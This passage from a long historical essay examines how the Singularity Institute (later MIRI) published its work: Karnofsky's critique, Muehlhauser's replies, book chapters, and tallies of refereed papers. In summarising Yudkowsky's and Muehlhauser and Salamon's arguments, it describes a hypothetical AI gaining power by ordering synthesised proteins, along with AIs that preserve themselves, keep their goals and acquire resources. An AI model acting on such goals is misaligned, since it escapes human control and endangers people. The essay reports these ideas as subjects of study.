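This answer works by making the AI do less. If Sobel is right that informed preferences often conflict, the spread will be highest on questions about how to live, where people might most want help. The AI also needs a rule for which 1,000 ways to consider. If 900 of them begin with a year at a city university, 850 might end with her leaving, and the AI would treat leaving as a fairly settled wish. Whoever chose the mix would largely have chosen the result, although Yudkowsky had designed the procedure to keep programmers from imposing their own values. He might have accepted this criticism, since he had called his measures ad hoc and expected to replace them. But the 2004 essay cited nobody, and a philosopher who knew Sobel's paper would have had to work out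 the connection alone.

Muehlhauser later discussed many of the same topics, with references. In *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) quoted a warning from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that human goals are ambiguous and that a careless design could lead powerful machines to put their own goals first.

### What the institute undertook to publish

In August 2011 the Singularity Institute made research its first priority for the next year or so. Muehlhauser had helped to write the strategic plan, but it did not mention journals or referees. It called for "public-facing academic deliverables" without specifying how many or where they would appear.

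Under the plan, the institute would set out the open problems in Friendly AI, estimate when AGI might arrive, and model in detail how an intelligence explosion could happen. For general readers, it promised more introductory material, videos, articles for futurist websites such as Singularity Hub and KurzweilAI, and Yudkowsky's books on rationality.

Under the Singularity Institute's plan, if donations stayed level, Yudkowsky would finish the books and then return to research, and four to eight more outside researchers would join as associates. If fundraising rose by $500,000 and stayed at that level, the institute would hire two more full-time researchers. A donor reading the plan in 2011 could not have worked out how many papers to expect by the end of 2012.

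A few months later, the LessWrong reader who had asked Muehlhauser about the institute's lack of rigor said more bluntly that essentially no academics believed it was doing high-quality research. Yudkowsky had recently said that most of the knowledge needed to build a Friendly AI was a rigorous understanding of AGI. If so, the reader argued, ordinary AI researchers should be able to recognise good work from the institute, and they weren't doing so. The reader was giving only one person's impression of academic opinion, but the argument makes it harder to blame the lack of recognition on the strangeness of the subject.

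### Karnofsky on output

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had been asking about the institute's output for some time. In May 2011, he and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was sympathetic to the institute, discussed whether it had produced papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn said that he knew little about its research. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, which many AI developers still didn't know about.

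A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky advised people not to donate to the institute. The review became the most upvoted article in LessWrong's history, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page. In the section on the organisation, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, he wrote that the institute seemed to publish little for the size of its staff. He added that the core staff seemed more interested in LessWrong posts and rationality training, and that Yudkowsky was writing popular books. Karnofsky did not think these activities advanced the theory of Friendly AI or reached the people most likely to build AGI. He also found the goal of publishing more papers too vague to hold anyone to.

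Karnofsky wanted the institute to attempt something that outsiders could recognise as impressive, such as a commercially useful invention or an endorsement from a respected person who clearly agreed with its arguments. He thought that without such tests, its staff could go on believing that they were unusually rational and that people who disagreed with them were not. He did not ask for journal articles in particular, and he did not count papers or staff.

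His review also gives some support to Muehlhauser's complaint about answering questions through blog posts. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, including the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, and still could not find clear answers to his main objections, one of which concerned what he called "tool" AI. Google Maps displays the best route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought that an AGI could similarly calculate the best way to achieve some result and explain it to a human, who would decide what to do. He thought an "agent", his term for a program that carried out the action itself, would be much more dangerous. He saw no public argument from the institute that AGI had to be an agent. The nearest thing he found was one of Yudkowsky's blog posts, which he thought was vague.

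Yudkowsky replied within weeks that tools also had hidden dangers, and that people would need experts in AI risk whichever kind of AI they built. Karnofsky got this answer much faster than he could have through a journal. But he had to read hundreds of posts to find out that they didn't already contain it, and most critics would have stopped long before that.

### The institute's replies

Muehlhauser agreed with many of Karnofsky's objections and thought the institute had never answered the others clearly in writing. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), he accepted that FHI published more and had more credibility, but argued that the two organisations complemented each other. FHI could produce refereed papers and books with Oxford University Press, while the Singularity Institute could do odder things that brought in new people, such as LessWrong and Yudkowsky's Harry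 Potter fan fiction. He also argued that inventing a commercial product would distract the institute from its work, and that research about events 30 years away could not give quick feedback.

He defended the low output by saying the institute had needed to build a movement first. A research team, he said, would cost at least a few million dollars a year and require enough people who cared about AI risk to include a few exceptional mathematicians.

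In a separate comment, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011. Before then, the institute had released some of its papers without authors' names. Now he had a dozen papers in development. He directed the research and would write the final drafts, while remote collaborators did 80% to 95% of the work. The institute had also hired Rachael Briggs, a philosopher with a strong record in decision theory, to explain Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory in a leading philosophy journal.

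One reader found it odd for a researcher to work on a dozen papers while contributing perhaps 5% of the effort to each. Yudkowsky commented that the improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, writing that money had not been the obstacle to many of them. He counted research papers among the things that cost less than others the institute had already paid for, such as flats for its visiting fellows in downtown Berkeley. This slightly weakens his own defence of the low output, because even if the institute was too poor to employ a research team, it could have published more of what it already knew.

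### What the papers were for

In June 2012 Alyssa Vance, who had criticised academic papers on LessWrong, asked Muehlhauser why the institute published such papers. By then he had disowned both of his 2011 posts, one arguing for publishing in journals and the other against it. He listed five purposes for the papers.

He wanted papers to attract clever people whom cheaper methods didn't reach, especially busy ones who used peer review to decide what to read. He said famous scientists receive several supposed unifications of quantum theory and relativity every month and need a quick way to sort them. Papers would also save the staff from explaining the same ideas to each interested person, though he thought a scholarly wiki might do this better. They would bring prestige and credibility and show that the institute could do serious research. Finally, writing them would push him to be clearer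 and to connect his claims to the evidence.

Muehlhauser noticed that producing original research was not on the list and chose not to add it, although he said that papers sometimes did produce some. The institute developed its ideas mainly in conversation. The day before, he had talked about Friendly AI for three hours with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Anna Salamon, and they had covered more than would fit in a 20-page paper because they shared so much background. He added that all new fields begin this way. Vance answered that, if so, papers would be a bad way to do research in those fields too.

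In March 2011, two of his five reasons for publishing were that outsiders might solve problems and find mistakes. In 2012 he still said that peer review often improved a paper, but he mainly wanted to publish in order to reach people and win their respect. This aim also makes his defence about movement-building less convincing, because if papers brought in able people who ignored blogs, publishing them was one way to build the movement.

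Vance suspected that people who dismissed the institute for lacking peer review would have found another reason. She asked for examples of anyone who had used peer review as a filter and then become a useful member of the community. Muehlhauser said he couldn't share his evidence yet. She also pointed out that a blog post could be well organised and have citations. He replied that writing such a post took more work than she thought, and that anyone who had done that work might as well turn the post into a paper.

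Vance was right that some of his purposes did not depend on referees. A careful technical report could save the staff from repeating themselves, and writing it could clarify their thinking. Only the filtering and some of the credibility required a journal or something like it. One reader said that Bostrom's papers had made him much more interested in the subject, partly because peer review gave them prestige but mostly because they were clear, rigorous and self-contained.

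### Later criticism from academics

As work on AI safety spread beyond the institute, academics began to study how the people doing it formed their beliefs. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, described an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They traced its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argued that outsiders need to understand this culture to evaluate its claims, which were starting to influence governments.

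*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) drew on their study to make a sharper criticism, that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation and that its members risked all coming to think alike. It proposed a code of conduct requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of attempts to find faults in their work. Outsiders could then check a claim wherever it appeared, which a referee's approval alone would not let them do.

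Work published only on forums can also be left out of the academic record. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed peer-reviewed research on AI safety and left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It acknowledged that this excluded a significant part of the field. Readers who relied on the review would have missed even good forum posts.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a piece of journalism in Transformer, reported complaints similar to Muehlhauser's about "volition". Researchers who study language processing said that newcomers from AI safety ignored the main academic venues and tended to reinvent existing methods. It also described a 2023 post by David Krueger, an AI professor, on why safety researchers outside universities didn't publish in the usual places. They told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write the papers, and were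 too busy. In 2011, Yudkowsky had given much the same reasons about skill and time.

These sources describe a much larger field than the one Muehlhauser was writing about, so they are only indirect evidence about the institute. Journals had also become less central to AI research as a whole. Transformer, whose main funder also pays for much AI safety work, found that researchers across machine learning relied on preprints, and that some overworked referees were having ChatGPT do their reviews. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences took about three months, which he considered far too long.

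Some alignment researchers have since decided to start a journal. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, they argue that existing journals and conferences serve parts of the field but have no suitable referees for some kinds of work. An editor might have had the same trouble with a rewritten *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004, since it would have needed a referee who knew the philosophy of desire and took superintelligent AI seriously.

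## Book chapters as a compromise

Edited volumes were the easiest part of academic publishing for the Singularity Institute's writers to enter, because the editors of a book about superintelligence had already decided that the subject was worth discussing. A journal editor might think the subject didn't belong in the journal, or might not find referees who knew it.

Contributors didn't need university posts, because editors invited people whose work they knew or put out an open call. A chapter could combine psychology, physics and economics in one long argument, which few specialist journals would print. Authors could usually keep a free copy on their websites. A chapter gave academics who disliked citing a website a publisher, a year and page numbers to cite. One commenter on Alyssa Vance's 2012 essay pointed out that in such a small field, anyone reviewing the literature would have to find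 the institute's papers and "at least pretend to have read" them.

### "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence"

Yudkowsky announced a draft of this chapter on SL4 on 7 April 2002, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The next day Ben Houston, a subscriber, sent comments on individual passages. Yudkowsky had written that existing programming languages were poorly suited to software that runs on many processors at once, and Houston replied that he had seen "truly amazing things" in computational pharmacology. A week after the announcement, Yudkowsky argued on the list with Ben Goertzel, one of the editors of the book that would include the chapter. In *Patterns and intelligence* (2002), they debated whether a process that people can apply to any problem, such as evolution, can also solve any problem.

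In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) accused AI researchers of "physics envy" for looking for one simple principle behind intelligence, such as logic or parallel processing, as physicists look for one equation behind many phenomena. He thought a mind was more like a body, whose organs depend on one another, so that losing one, such as the heart, can stop the whole body from working.

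Yudkowsky used a simplified eye to explain why all humans share the same complicated parts. Suppose an eye needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene occurs independently in 20% of people. Only one person in 3,125 (0.2⁵) would have a complete eye. Such an organ therefore has to evolve in stages, and each part must become common before later parts can rely on it. He concluded that AI researchers should study what all human minds have in common and pay less attention to what makes one person cleverer than another.

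The rest of the chapter divides the mind into five levels. Code is at the bottom, followed by the senses and then concepts, which the mind draws from experience. Thoughts combine concepts as a sentence combines words, and deliberation uses sequences of thoughts to explain, predict or plan. Yudkowsky cited evolutionary psychologists and neuroscientists, so the chapter looks much more like academic work than *Creating Friendly AI* does.

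Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), who edited *Artificial General Intelligence*, gave the chapter about two pages of their introduction. They called it "an original and detailed cognitive-science theory", but noted that the AI design based on it was still only a concept. In the preface they explained that they had gathered papers from colleagues, including many who disagreed with them, but they did not mention referees. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was on the board of the Springer series, but a series board does not normally check each chapter.

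### Two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*

Yudkowsky wrote two chapters in 2005 for the book that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković were editing. On 4 June 2006, he sent them to SL4 and seven other mailing lists and asked readers to report any "gross mistakes" while he could still make changes (Yudkowsky, 2006, *Two draft papers*). He called the AI chapter, which was of normal length, the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and said that links to *Creating Friendly AI*, his treatise from five years earlier, should now lead to it.

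In the other chapter, he described how common errors in judgement affect the way people think about disasters. For example, people who have lived through small floods tend to treat them as the worst that can happen, when they should take them as a sign that larger floods are possible.

#### The argument about AI

Yudkowsky (2006) began *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* by arguing that people were overconfident in their understanding of AI because they pictured a human mind inside a machine. He gave the example of old science-fiction magazine covers that showed alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists assumed that a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would be attracted to human women. Yudkowsky thought people made the same mistake when they claimed that an AI would naturally want power or be kind, since the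 range of possible AIs is far wider than the single design human brains share.

He also warned against assuming that an AI would do something because it could. He imagined someone reasoning that a superintelligence could bake a city-sized cheesecake, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument omits any motive for the AI to bake them. Predictions that AI will cure all diseases or exterminate humanity often omit the motive too.

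The AI's motives therefore depend on its design, and Yudkowsky described two ways its designers can go wrong. In a philosophical failure, they build what they wanted and find that they should not have wanted it, as idealists in the late 19th century might have built an AI to bring about communism. In a technical failure, the program does not do what its designers think it does. His example was Bill Hibbard's plan for an AI that learns to recognise human happiness. Yudkowsky thought such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

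He compared an AI's self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In a reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split other atoms, and physicists write *k* for the average number of further splits each one causes. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to *k* more on average. If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement starts a chain that dies out after an average of about 1,667 improvements (1/(1 − 0.9994)). If *k* is 1.0006, the expected number has no limit. A very small change in design could therefore separate an AI that stalls from one that far surpasses humans, and its builders might have little warning.

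In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, such an AI learns to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and pays or tricks someone into mixing the products. The products form simple molecular machines, which build better ones, so the AI does not need an army of robots. He thought even an AI indifferent to people would endanger them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

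If all this is right, someone has to work out how to make an AI Friendly before anyone builds one that can improve itself this way. Yudkowsky rejected plans that needed every AI project in the world to cooperate, since a single careless project could ruin them. He preferred research that a small group could finish alone. He thought so few AI researchers had taken up the problem because, after the field's past failures, it already took courage to talk openly about human-level AI, and Friendly AI was "two levels up" from that.

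#### What readers and editors asked for

The chain reaction shows how much could depend on *k*, but not what *k* would be for an AI. Physicists can measure *k* for uranium, but nobody could measure it for a program that didn't exist. An AI's *k* might well fall as the easy improvements ran out.

Robin Hanson (2006) raised a related problem in *Two draft papers*, six days after the drafts appeared. He thought the chapter on judgement was excellent, but said that Yudkowsky was relying "almost entirely on unarticulated intuitions" about the rapid growth of an isolated AI. The only real argument Hanson found was that an AI could rewrite its own code from scratch, whereas humans have not redesigned their brains.

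Hanson suggested that knowledge grows in the largest system that can share it. Genes spread through a species, so no single family improves much faster than the rest. People share ideas through language, so most innovation comes from the wider economy, even though a person can share ideas far more easily within their own head than with others. To pull ahead of everyone else, an AI would need a much better way of producing knowledge, and it would have to be enormously easier for the AI to share that knowledge internally than with others.

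Yudkowsky had time to respond before the book came out in 2008, but Hanson was still making much the same objection on Overcoming Bias that November. Hanson could only post his comments on a mailing list, whereas a strict referee could have refused to pass the chapter without an answer.

The editors made at least one useful demand, which Yudkowsky described to Hibbard on 6 June 2006. They asked him to quote particular people who held the views he was attacking. He found this difficult because most of his opponents had argued in conversation or by email, and he thought it unfair to hold a quick email to the standard of a paper. He had searched Hibbard's journal articles for a passage to cite. Hibbard was open to criticism in the book partly because he had published in a refereed journal.

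Hibbard complained that the passage dated from 2001 and that he had since changed his proposal. In a 2004 paper, he had suggested that the AI keep updating its idea of human happiness, with the people it currently recognised confirming or correcting it. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference and repeated his 2003 warning that such training would seem to work only while the AI was weak.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth and of confusing a general framework, in which an AI learns from rewards, with one old kind of neural network. Yudkowsky offered to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's response and stating that Hibbard no longer considered the passage representative. A book chapter gave Yudkowsky more space than most journals would have, but far less than his own website, and he admitted that he hadn't had room to discuss anything in detail.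 He would have liked to use AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal intelligent agent, as a clearer example, but it would have taken too long to introduce.

### *Singularity Hypotheses*

The institute's next chapters went through a more formal process. In *The Singularity Hypothesis*, an open call for essays, Eden, Søraker and Moor promised a "peer-reviewed" volume from the publisher Springer. They and their co-editor, Eric Steinhart, worked in computer science and philosophy departments at four universities. They asked for abstracts by 15 January 2011 and essays of around 7,000 words by 30 September, and warned that essays three times that length were unlikely to fit. They planned to announce their decisions on "30 February 2012".

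Someone posted the call on LessWrong under the title *singularity nonfiction compilation to be written*. One reader considered submitting an introduction to the institute's views but had too many topics for 15 pages and expected to cite mostly Yudkowsky and people who agreed with him. Another predicted that well-known people would get the places, "probably with a heavy bias toward academics". The editors, however, put a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both from the institute, directly after their own overview.

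#### "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"

Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there was a substantial chance that people would create human-level AI before 2100, and that much more capable AI would probably follow through an intelligence explosion. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could bring enormous benefits.

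On timing, they began with evidence that experts are bad at this kind of forecast, and they offered no date of their own. They listed things that might delay human-level AI, such as an end to rapid improvements in computer chips or the collapse of society, and things that might bring it forward, such as better algorithms, larger datasets and progress in neuroscience. They concluded that nobody should be confident about the date, which leaves a real chance that it will be this century.

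To argue for an intelligence explosion, they compared brains with computers. A computer can fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 75 metres per second, and signals in a wire travel more than a million times faster. Because neurons fire slowly, the brain can't quickly do any calculation that needs more than about 100 steps in sequence. Software can also copy itself onto new machines as soon as someone buys them, whereas a new human expert takes decades to raise and train. An AI as good at AI research as its makers would therefore soon have advantages over them.

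The danger comes from goals that are useful for almost any purpose. Whether an AI's goal is to prove theorems or make paper clips, it will do better if it survives, keeps its present aims and acquires more resources, some of which people may need. Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended speeding up safety research relative to research on making AI more powerful.

Yudkowsky had already argued for most of this, but Muehlhauser and Salamon supported it differently. They stated their argument at the start, gave reasons to doubt their forecast, and cited a neuroscience textbook for the speed of nerve signals where Yudkowsky might have used an analogy. Their reference list fills several pages, whereas Yudkowsky's treatises had cited little or no academic work. A sceptical reader could check each part of the argument and see which claims had independent support. The facts about brains and forecasting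 come from outside researchers, but the claims about the goals an AI would have rest mainly on work by people who already shared Muehlhauser and Salamon's concerns.

Muehlhauser also wrote a chapter with Louie Helm, *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, which covers some of the same topics as *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. They imagined an all-powerful genie that asks for a set of moral principles and will enforce it exactly, everywhere. If someone tells the genie to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with digital minds that repeat one pleasant experience for ever. Muehlhauser and Helm argued that other familiar moral theories lead to equally unwelcome results. They cited research in psychology and neuroscience to show that people poorly understand their own values, and suggested further work on what people would want if they knew more.

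#### Reviewers and printed replies

Muehlhauser told Vance in June 2012 that reviewers had sent him comments on both chapters. He acted on those he found useful, ignored the rest, and published what he called "significantly improved papers". Other authors had told him of similar experiences. This is good evidence that review helped, since he had argued against journals a year earlier and had little reason to overstate its value. But he gave no examples of what he changed. His account also suggests that the reviewers had limited power, because he chose which comments to act on and the editors still printed the chapters.

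The editors printed critics' responses beside the essays, a check that journals seldom provide. In *The Singularity Hypothesis*, Hanson's reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon directly follows their chapter. Hanson argued that their worries had little to do with machines being artificial or intelligent. He thought each generation's values differ from the last one's, and that faster change makes the differences larger within a single lifetime. If he was right, people who feared AI because its values might differ from theirs should also have feared any other rapid change. Muehlhauser and Salamon could answer that human descendants inherit most human values, while an AI need not inherit any.

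*Singularity Hypotheses* also reached beyond people who took the idea seriously. Springer's contents list includes a part called "Skepticism", and Nazaretyan (2014) reviewed the book for *Minds and Machines*, one of the journals Muehlhauser had said AGI researchers read.

### The *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" for a handbook edited by the philosophers Keith Frankish and William Ramsey. Handbook editors choose authors to survey each part of a field. As with other edited volumes, Frankish and Ramsey may not have sent every chapter to referees.

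The chapter begins with a problem that banks could already face. A program recommends which mortgage applications to approve, and a rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the program is never given an applicant's race, yet tests show that it favours white applicants over equally qualified black ones. If the program is a neural network, the bank may never find out why. If it is a decision tree, which works through a series of explicit yes-or-no questions, inspectors may discover that it uses addresses that reveal who grew up in a poor area. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that programs with social duties should be open to inspection and hard to manipulate, and that someone must be responsible when they fail.

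Bostrom and Yudkowsky then asked when a machine would deserve moral consideration for its own sake. They proposed that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have equal moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Even so, familiar rules could be hard to apply. If a court sentenced a digital mind that runs at a thousand times human speed to two years in prison, the mind might experience those two years in less than a day. The chapter discusses superintelligence only near the end, after several problems that a reader could accept without believing in an intelligence explosion.

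In Bostrom, Yudkowsky had the kind of established academic co-author that Muehlhauser had recommended in 2011.

### The wait for print, and other costs

Muehlhauser had complained that a journal would add a delay of a few months to two years, but in each case printing took close to two years or longer.

| Work | Draft | Print | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" | April 2002 | 2007 | About 5 years |
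| Yudkowsky's chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* | Written 2005, public June 2006 | 2008 | About 3 years from writing, 2 from the public draft |
| The institute's chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses* | Due September 2011 | Dated 2012, on sale by April 2013 | 15 to 18 months |
| "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" | 2011 | 2014 | About 3 years |

The longest delay was not Yudkowsky's fault. Peter Voss, an AI developer, also wrote a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) described it that August as part of a "forthcoming" volume, which was then going to be called *Real AI*. The editors wrote in the preface that the book had been three years in the making. They may have written this around 2005 and then waited for the book to be printed.

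Readers online lost little, because Yudkowsky had already posted the text. But a chapter can be out of date before it appears if its author's views change quickly. Yudkowsky said in 2004 that he had already moved on from everything he had tried to write in the previous three years. "Levels of Organization" dates from that period, but it was printed in 2007 with an introduction that presented it as his current approach.

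Free copies also spared readers the price of an academic hardback, which can exceed $100. Few individuals buy such books, and a reader without a university library probably relied on the author's website. Yudkowsky let anyone copy the AI chapter (Yudkowsky 2008) from his site if they credited him and left the text unchanged, but the page still described it as a draft for the Oxford book. MIRI's Korean translation also uses a draft, dated 31 August 2006. Scholars could cite the printed chapter, but many other people read a version from before the final edits.

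Some of the editors were also close to the authors. Goertzel joined the institute in the year his book appeared, and Bostrom was advising it while he edited Yudkowsky's chapters. They knew the subject better than most editors and were willing to argue with Yudkowsky, as Goertzel did on SL4. But they had already decided that his work was worth printing, so a sceptic could not treat their approval as neutral. Eden and his colleagues are better evidence of outside interest, because they worked in ordinary university departments and asked critics to reply in print.

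## How much of the work was refereed

Luke Muehlhauser wrote in March 2011 that the institute had published nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal. In October 2014 a critic who posted on Tumblr as su3su2u1 counted 6 peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations since the organisation was founded. Readers can check both claims against MIRI's own list of publications, but the result depends heavily on whether they count book chapters, workshop papers and conference talks as refereed.

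### Counting from MIRI's list

MIRI's page *All MIRI Publications* lists 84 works from 2001 to 2015, excluding books. Many came out more than once, usually as a technical report first. The table counts each work once, in the most closely checked form it had reached by the end of 2015, and dates it by that form. The self-published column includes three preprints for which the page lists no other outlet.

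| Year | Self-published | Book chapter | Workshop | Conference | Journal or magazine | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001–2008 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2009 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 2010 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 2011 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2012 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 2013 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 2014 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| 2015 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
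| Total | 45 | 7 | 3 | 19 | 10 | 84 |

Muehlhauser was right about journals. The first articles came out in 2012, twelve years after the institute's founding.

Bostrom co-wrote four of the ten journal and magazine articles, and Yudkowsky wrote none. One article is about choosing human embryos for intelligence and has little to do with AI. None of the ten presents MIRI's mathematics, which by the end of 2015 had appeared at conferences and workshops but not in a journal.

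Seven of the ten conference papers from 2011 onwards appeared at the annual conference on artificial general intelligence, where people already thought human-level AI was worth studying. The clearest case of outside specialists judging MIRI's work is probably a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which went to a conference on interactive theorem proving, the use of software to construct and check proofs. The referees there could judge the paper without caring about superintelligence.

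MIRI self-published far more in 2013 than in any other year, but many of the items were short. According to MIRI, one workshop that December led to seven brief technical reports. The whole of *Creating Friendly AI* also counts as one work in the table, so the number of items is a poor guide to the amount of writing.

### Strict and loose definitions

The narrowest reasonable definition of "refereed" includes journals and those conferences whose reviewers read full papers. The broadest also includes anything that someone outside the institute selected.

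| What counts as refereed | Works | Share of 84 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Journals and magazines only | 10 | 12% |
| Also the conference papers from 2011 onwards | 20 | 24% |
| Also the conference papers from 2009 and 2010 | 29 | 35% |
| Also book chapters and workshop papers | 39 | 46% |

By the end of 2015, about a quarter of the works on MIRI's list had been refereed under a strict definition, and a little under half under a loose one. Three of the self-published works later appeared at a conference or in an edited book.

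The nine conference papers from 2009 and 2010 make the largest difference to how much of the work counts as refereed. They all come from meetings on computing and philosophy, and MIRI's list gives no printed proceedings for two of them. Kaj Sotala, who became a research fellow at the institute in late 2012, gave one of the 2010 papers. In *Academic Papers*, on his website, he lists it under "peer-reviewed conference presentations", separately from his peer-reviewed conference papers. Someone evidently judged the submission, but it isn't clear whether they read the whole argument.

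In the comments on *Three new papers on AI risk*, a 2012 LessWrong post, someone close to the institute counted five peer-reviewed publications for 2000 to 2011: Yudkowsky's three book chapters and two papers from the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. The loose definition gives 14 for the same years because it includes the nine philosophy conference papers. The institute was keen to advertise its refereed work and was unlikely to have forgotten nine papers, so their omission is fairly good evidence that its own people did not think of them as peer-reviewed.

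The same commenter did count chapters, including "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", although the preface to its book doesn't mention referees. There is better evidence that the chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses* were refereed, since Muehlhauser described the reviewers' comments on his. MIRI said its researchers and associates had four chapters in that book. The table lists only three because the fourth is a shortened reprint of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI risk.

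Workshop papers are just as hard to classify as refereed or unrefereed. Sotala lists his paper for a 2015 workshop on AI and ethics as a peer-reviewed conference paper, because the workshop was part of a large AI conference. MIRI announced that the workshop had "accepted" it, so there was some selection, though it was probably less strict than at the main conference.

Even the ten articles counted as journal articles may not all have been refereed. Two appeared in magazines, *Communications of the ACM* and *Think* (subtitled *Philosophy for Everyone*). Another, by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. When LessWrong members discussed an earlier issue of that journal on the Singularity, one warned that editors often invite the papers for special issues of this kind and ask for few corrections, though he couldn't say whether this journal did so.

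Referees also do not always see the full work. Two of the four conference papers from 2015 are abridged versions of longer preprints, so the referees judged only the short versions.

Without the organisers' and editors' records, nobody can be certain how the nine philosophy conference papers, the three earliest chapters and the two magazine articles were reviewed. These 14 works could change the refereed total considerably, but even if all of them were refereed, refereed works would not be a majority of the 84.

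### Whose work, and which work

The list also includes work by people outside the institute's staff. Two of the three conference papers from 2012 are by Bill Hibbard, Yudkowsky's old opponent. By then Hibbard was a research associate, one of the institute's outside collaborators, and had won a $1,000 prize from the institute for one of the papers, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012).

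This matters for Muehlhauser's report that 2012 had brought more peer-reviewed publications than all earlier years combined. The commenter on *Three new papers on AI risk* first listed eight for 2012 and five for all earlier years. Four of the eight, all book chapters, were then delayed until 2013. The commenter replaced them with four conference papers, but half of the new list was by research associates. Of the four by research fellows, three had Sotala as an author, who had joined only late that year, and the other was Shulman and Bostrom's article. The rise in 2012 was real, but much of it came from the institute taking on people who already published.

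The 84 works also leave out most of what the institute's circle wrote. *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* alone contains more than 300 of Yudkowsky's blog posts, and counting each as a work would lower the refereed share on the loose definition from 46% to about 10%. It is reasonable to leave out posts on how to avoid biased thinking when measuring how much of the institute's research was refereed. But a survey of where its arguments about AI appeared has to include the blog, since Yudkowsky made many of them there first.

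MIRI has also changed the list over time. It added four older articles to its research page after April 2013, and the commenter had counted a 2012 conference paper by Daniel Dewey that is not on the list now. These changes affect only individual papers, so they don't alter the general picture.

People also used "published" in different senses. MIRI announced on its blog that a paper on timeless decision theory by its former research fellow Alex Altair had been "published", but lists it as a working paper. On LessWrong, someone defended the institute by pointing to the academic papers on its website. Another member replied that these were technical reports, and that a paper becomes an academic publication when a reputable journal accepts it. Besides refereeing, this member wanted journals to provide a place to print criticism, a promise to keep the paper available, and an entry in the indexes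 that researchers search.

The institute sometimes measured unpublished results by the number of papers they could yield. Its December 2012 newsletter reported that participants in its first mathematics workshop thought their result was worth "1-3 papers if published". The four participants wrote it up in 2013 as *Definability of "Truth" in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI still lists the paper as a draft.

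### The argument of October 2014

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had done odd jobs for MIRI some years before, collected the dispute with su3su2u1 in *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014). The critic, who had a doctorate in physics and worked in machine learning, had called MIRI "primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization". "Fanfic" referred to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story.

The critic's figures were roughly right. By that October, MIRI's list had eight journal and magazine articles, or six without *Think* and *Communications of the ACM*. (MIRI dates a ninth, in *Physica Scripta*, to 2014, while Sotala dates it to 2015.) The list also had 15 conference papers, where the critic counted 13. The critic did not mention book chapters, of which there were seven by the end of the year. With the chapters and one workshop paper, the total would be 31 instead of 19.

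Alexander and a MIRI employee called Robby did not dispute that the numbers were low. Their first explanation was that until 2013 MIRI had mainly tried to make people aware of the problem. In 2008 its website listed its activities as research, education and outreach. Alexander compared this work to a campaign against global warming, which succeeds if the public and politicians take notice. He thought MIRI had done this job very well and had only just turned to mathematics.

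The critic called this a "reframing of the past history". In talks well before 2013, the institute's staff had described research on Friendly AI as their main purpose and claimed that they were better placed than academics to do it. The institute's documents partly support the critic. In 2011, MIRI described itself as a leading organisation "dedicated to researching artificial intelligence risks" and made research its first priority for that year. Alexander's explanation fits the mathematics, where MIRI had changed course, but it fits less well with the earlier research on forecasting and strategy, which the institute did carry out and mostly put on its own website.

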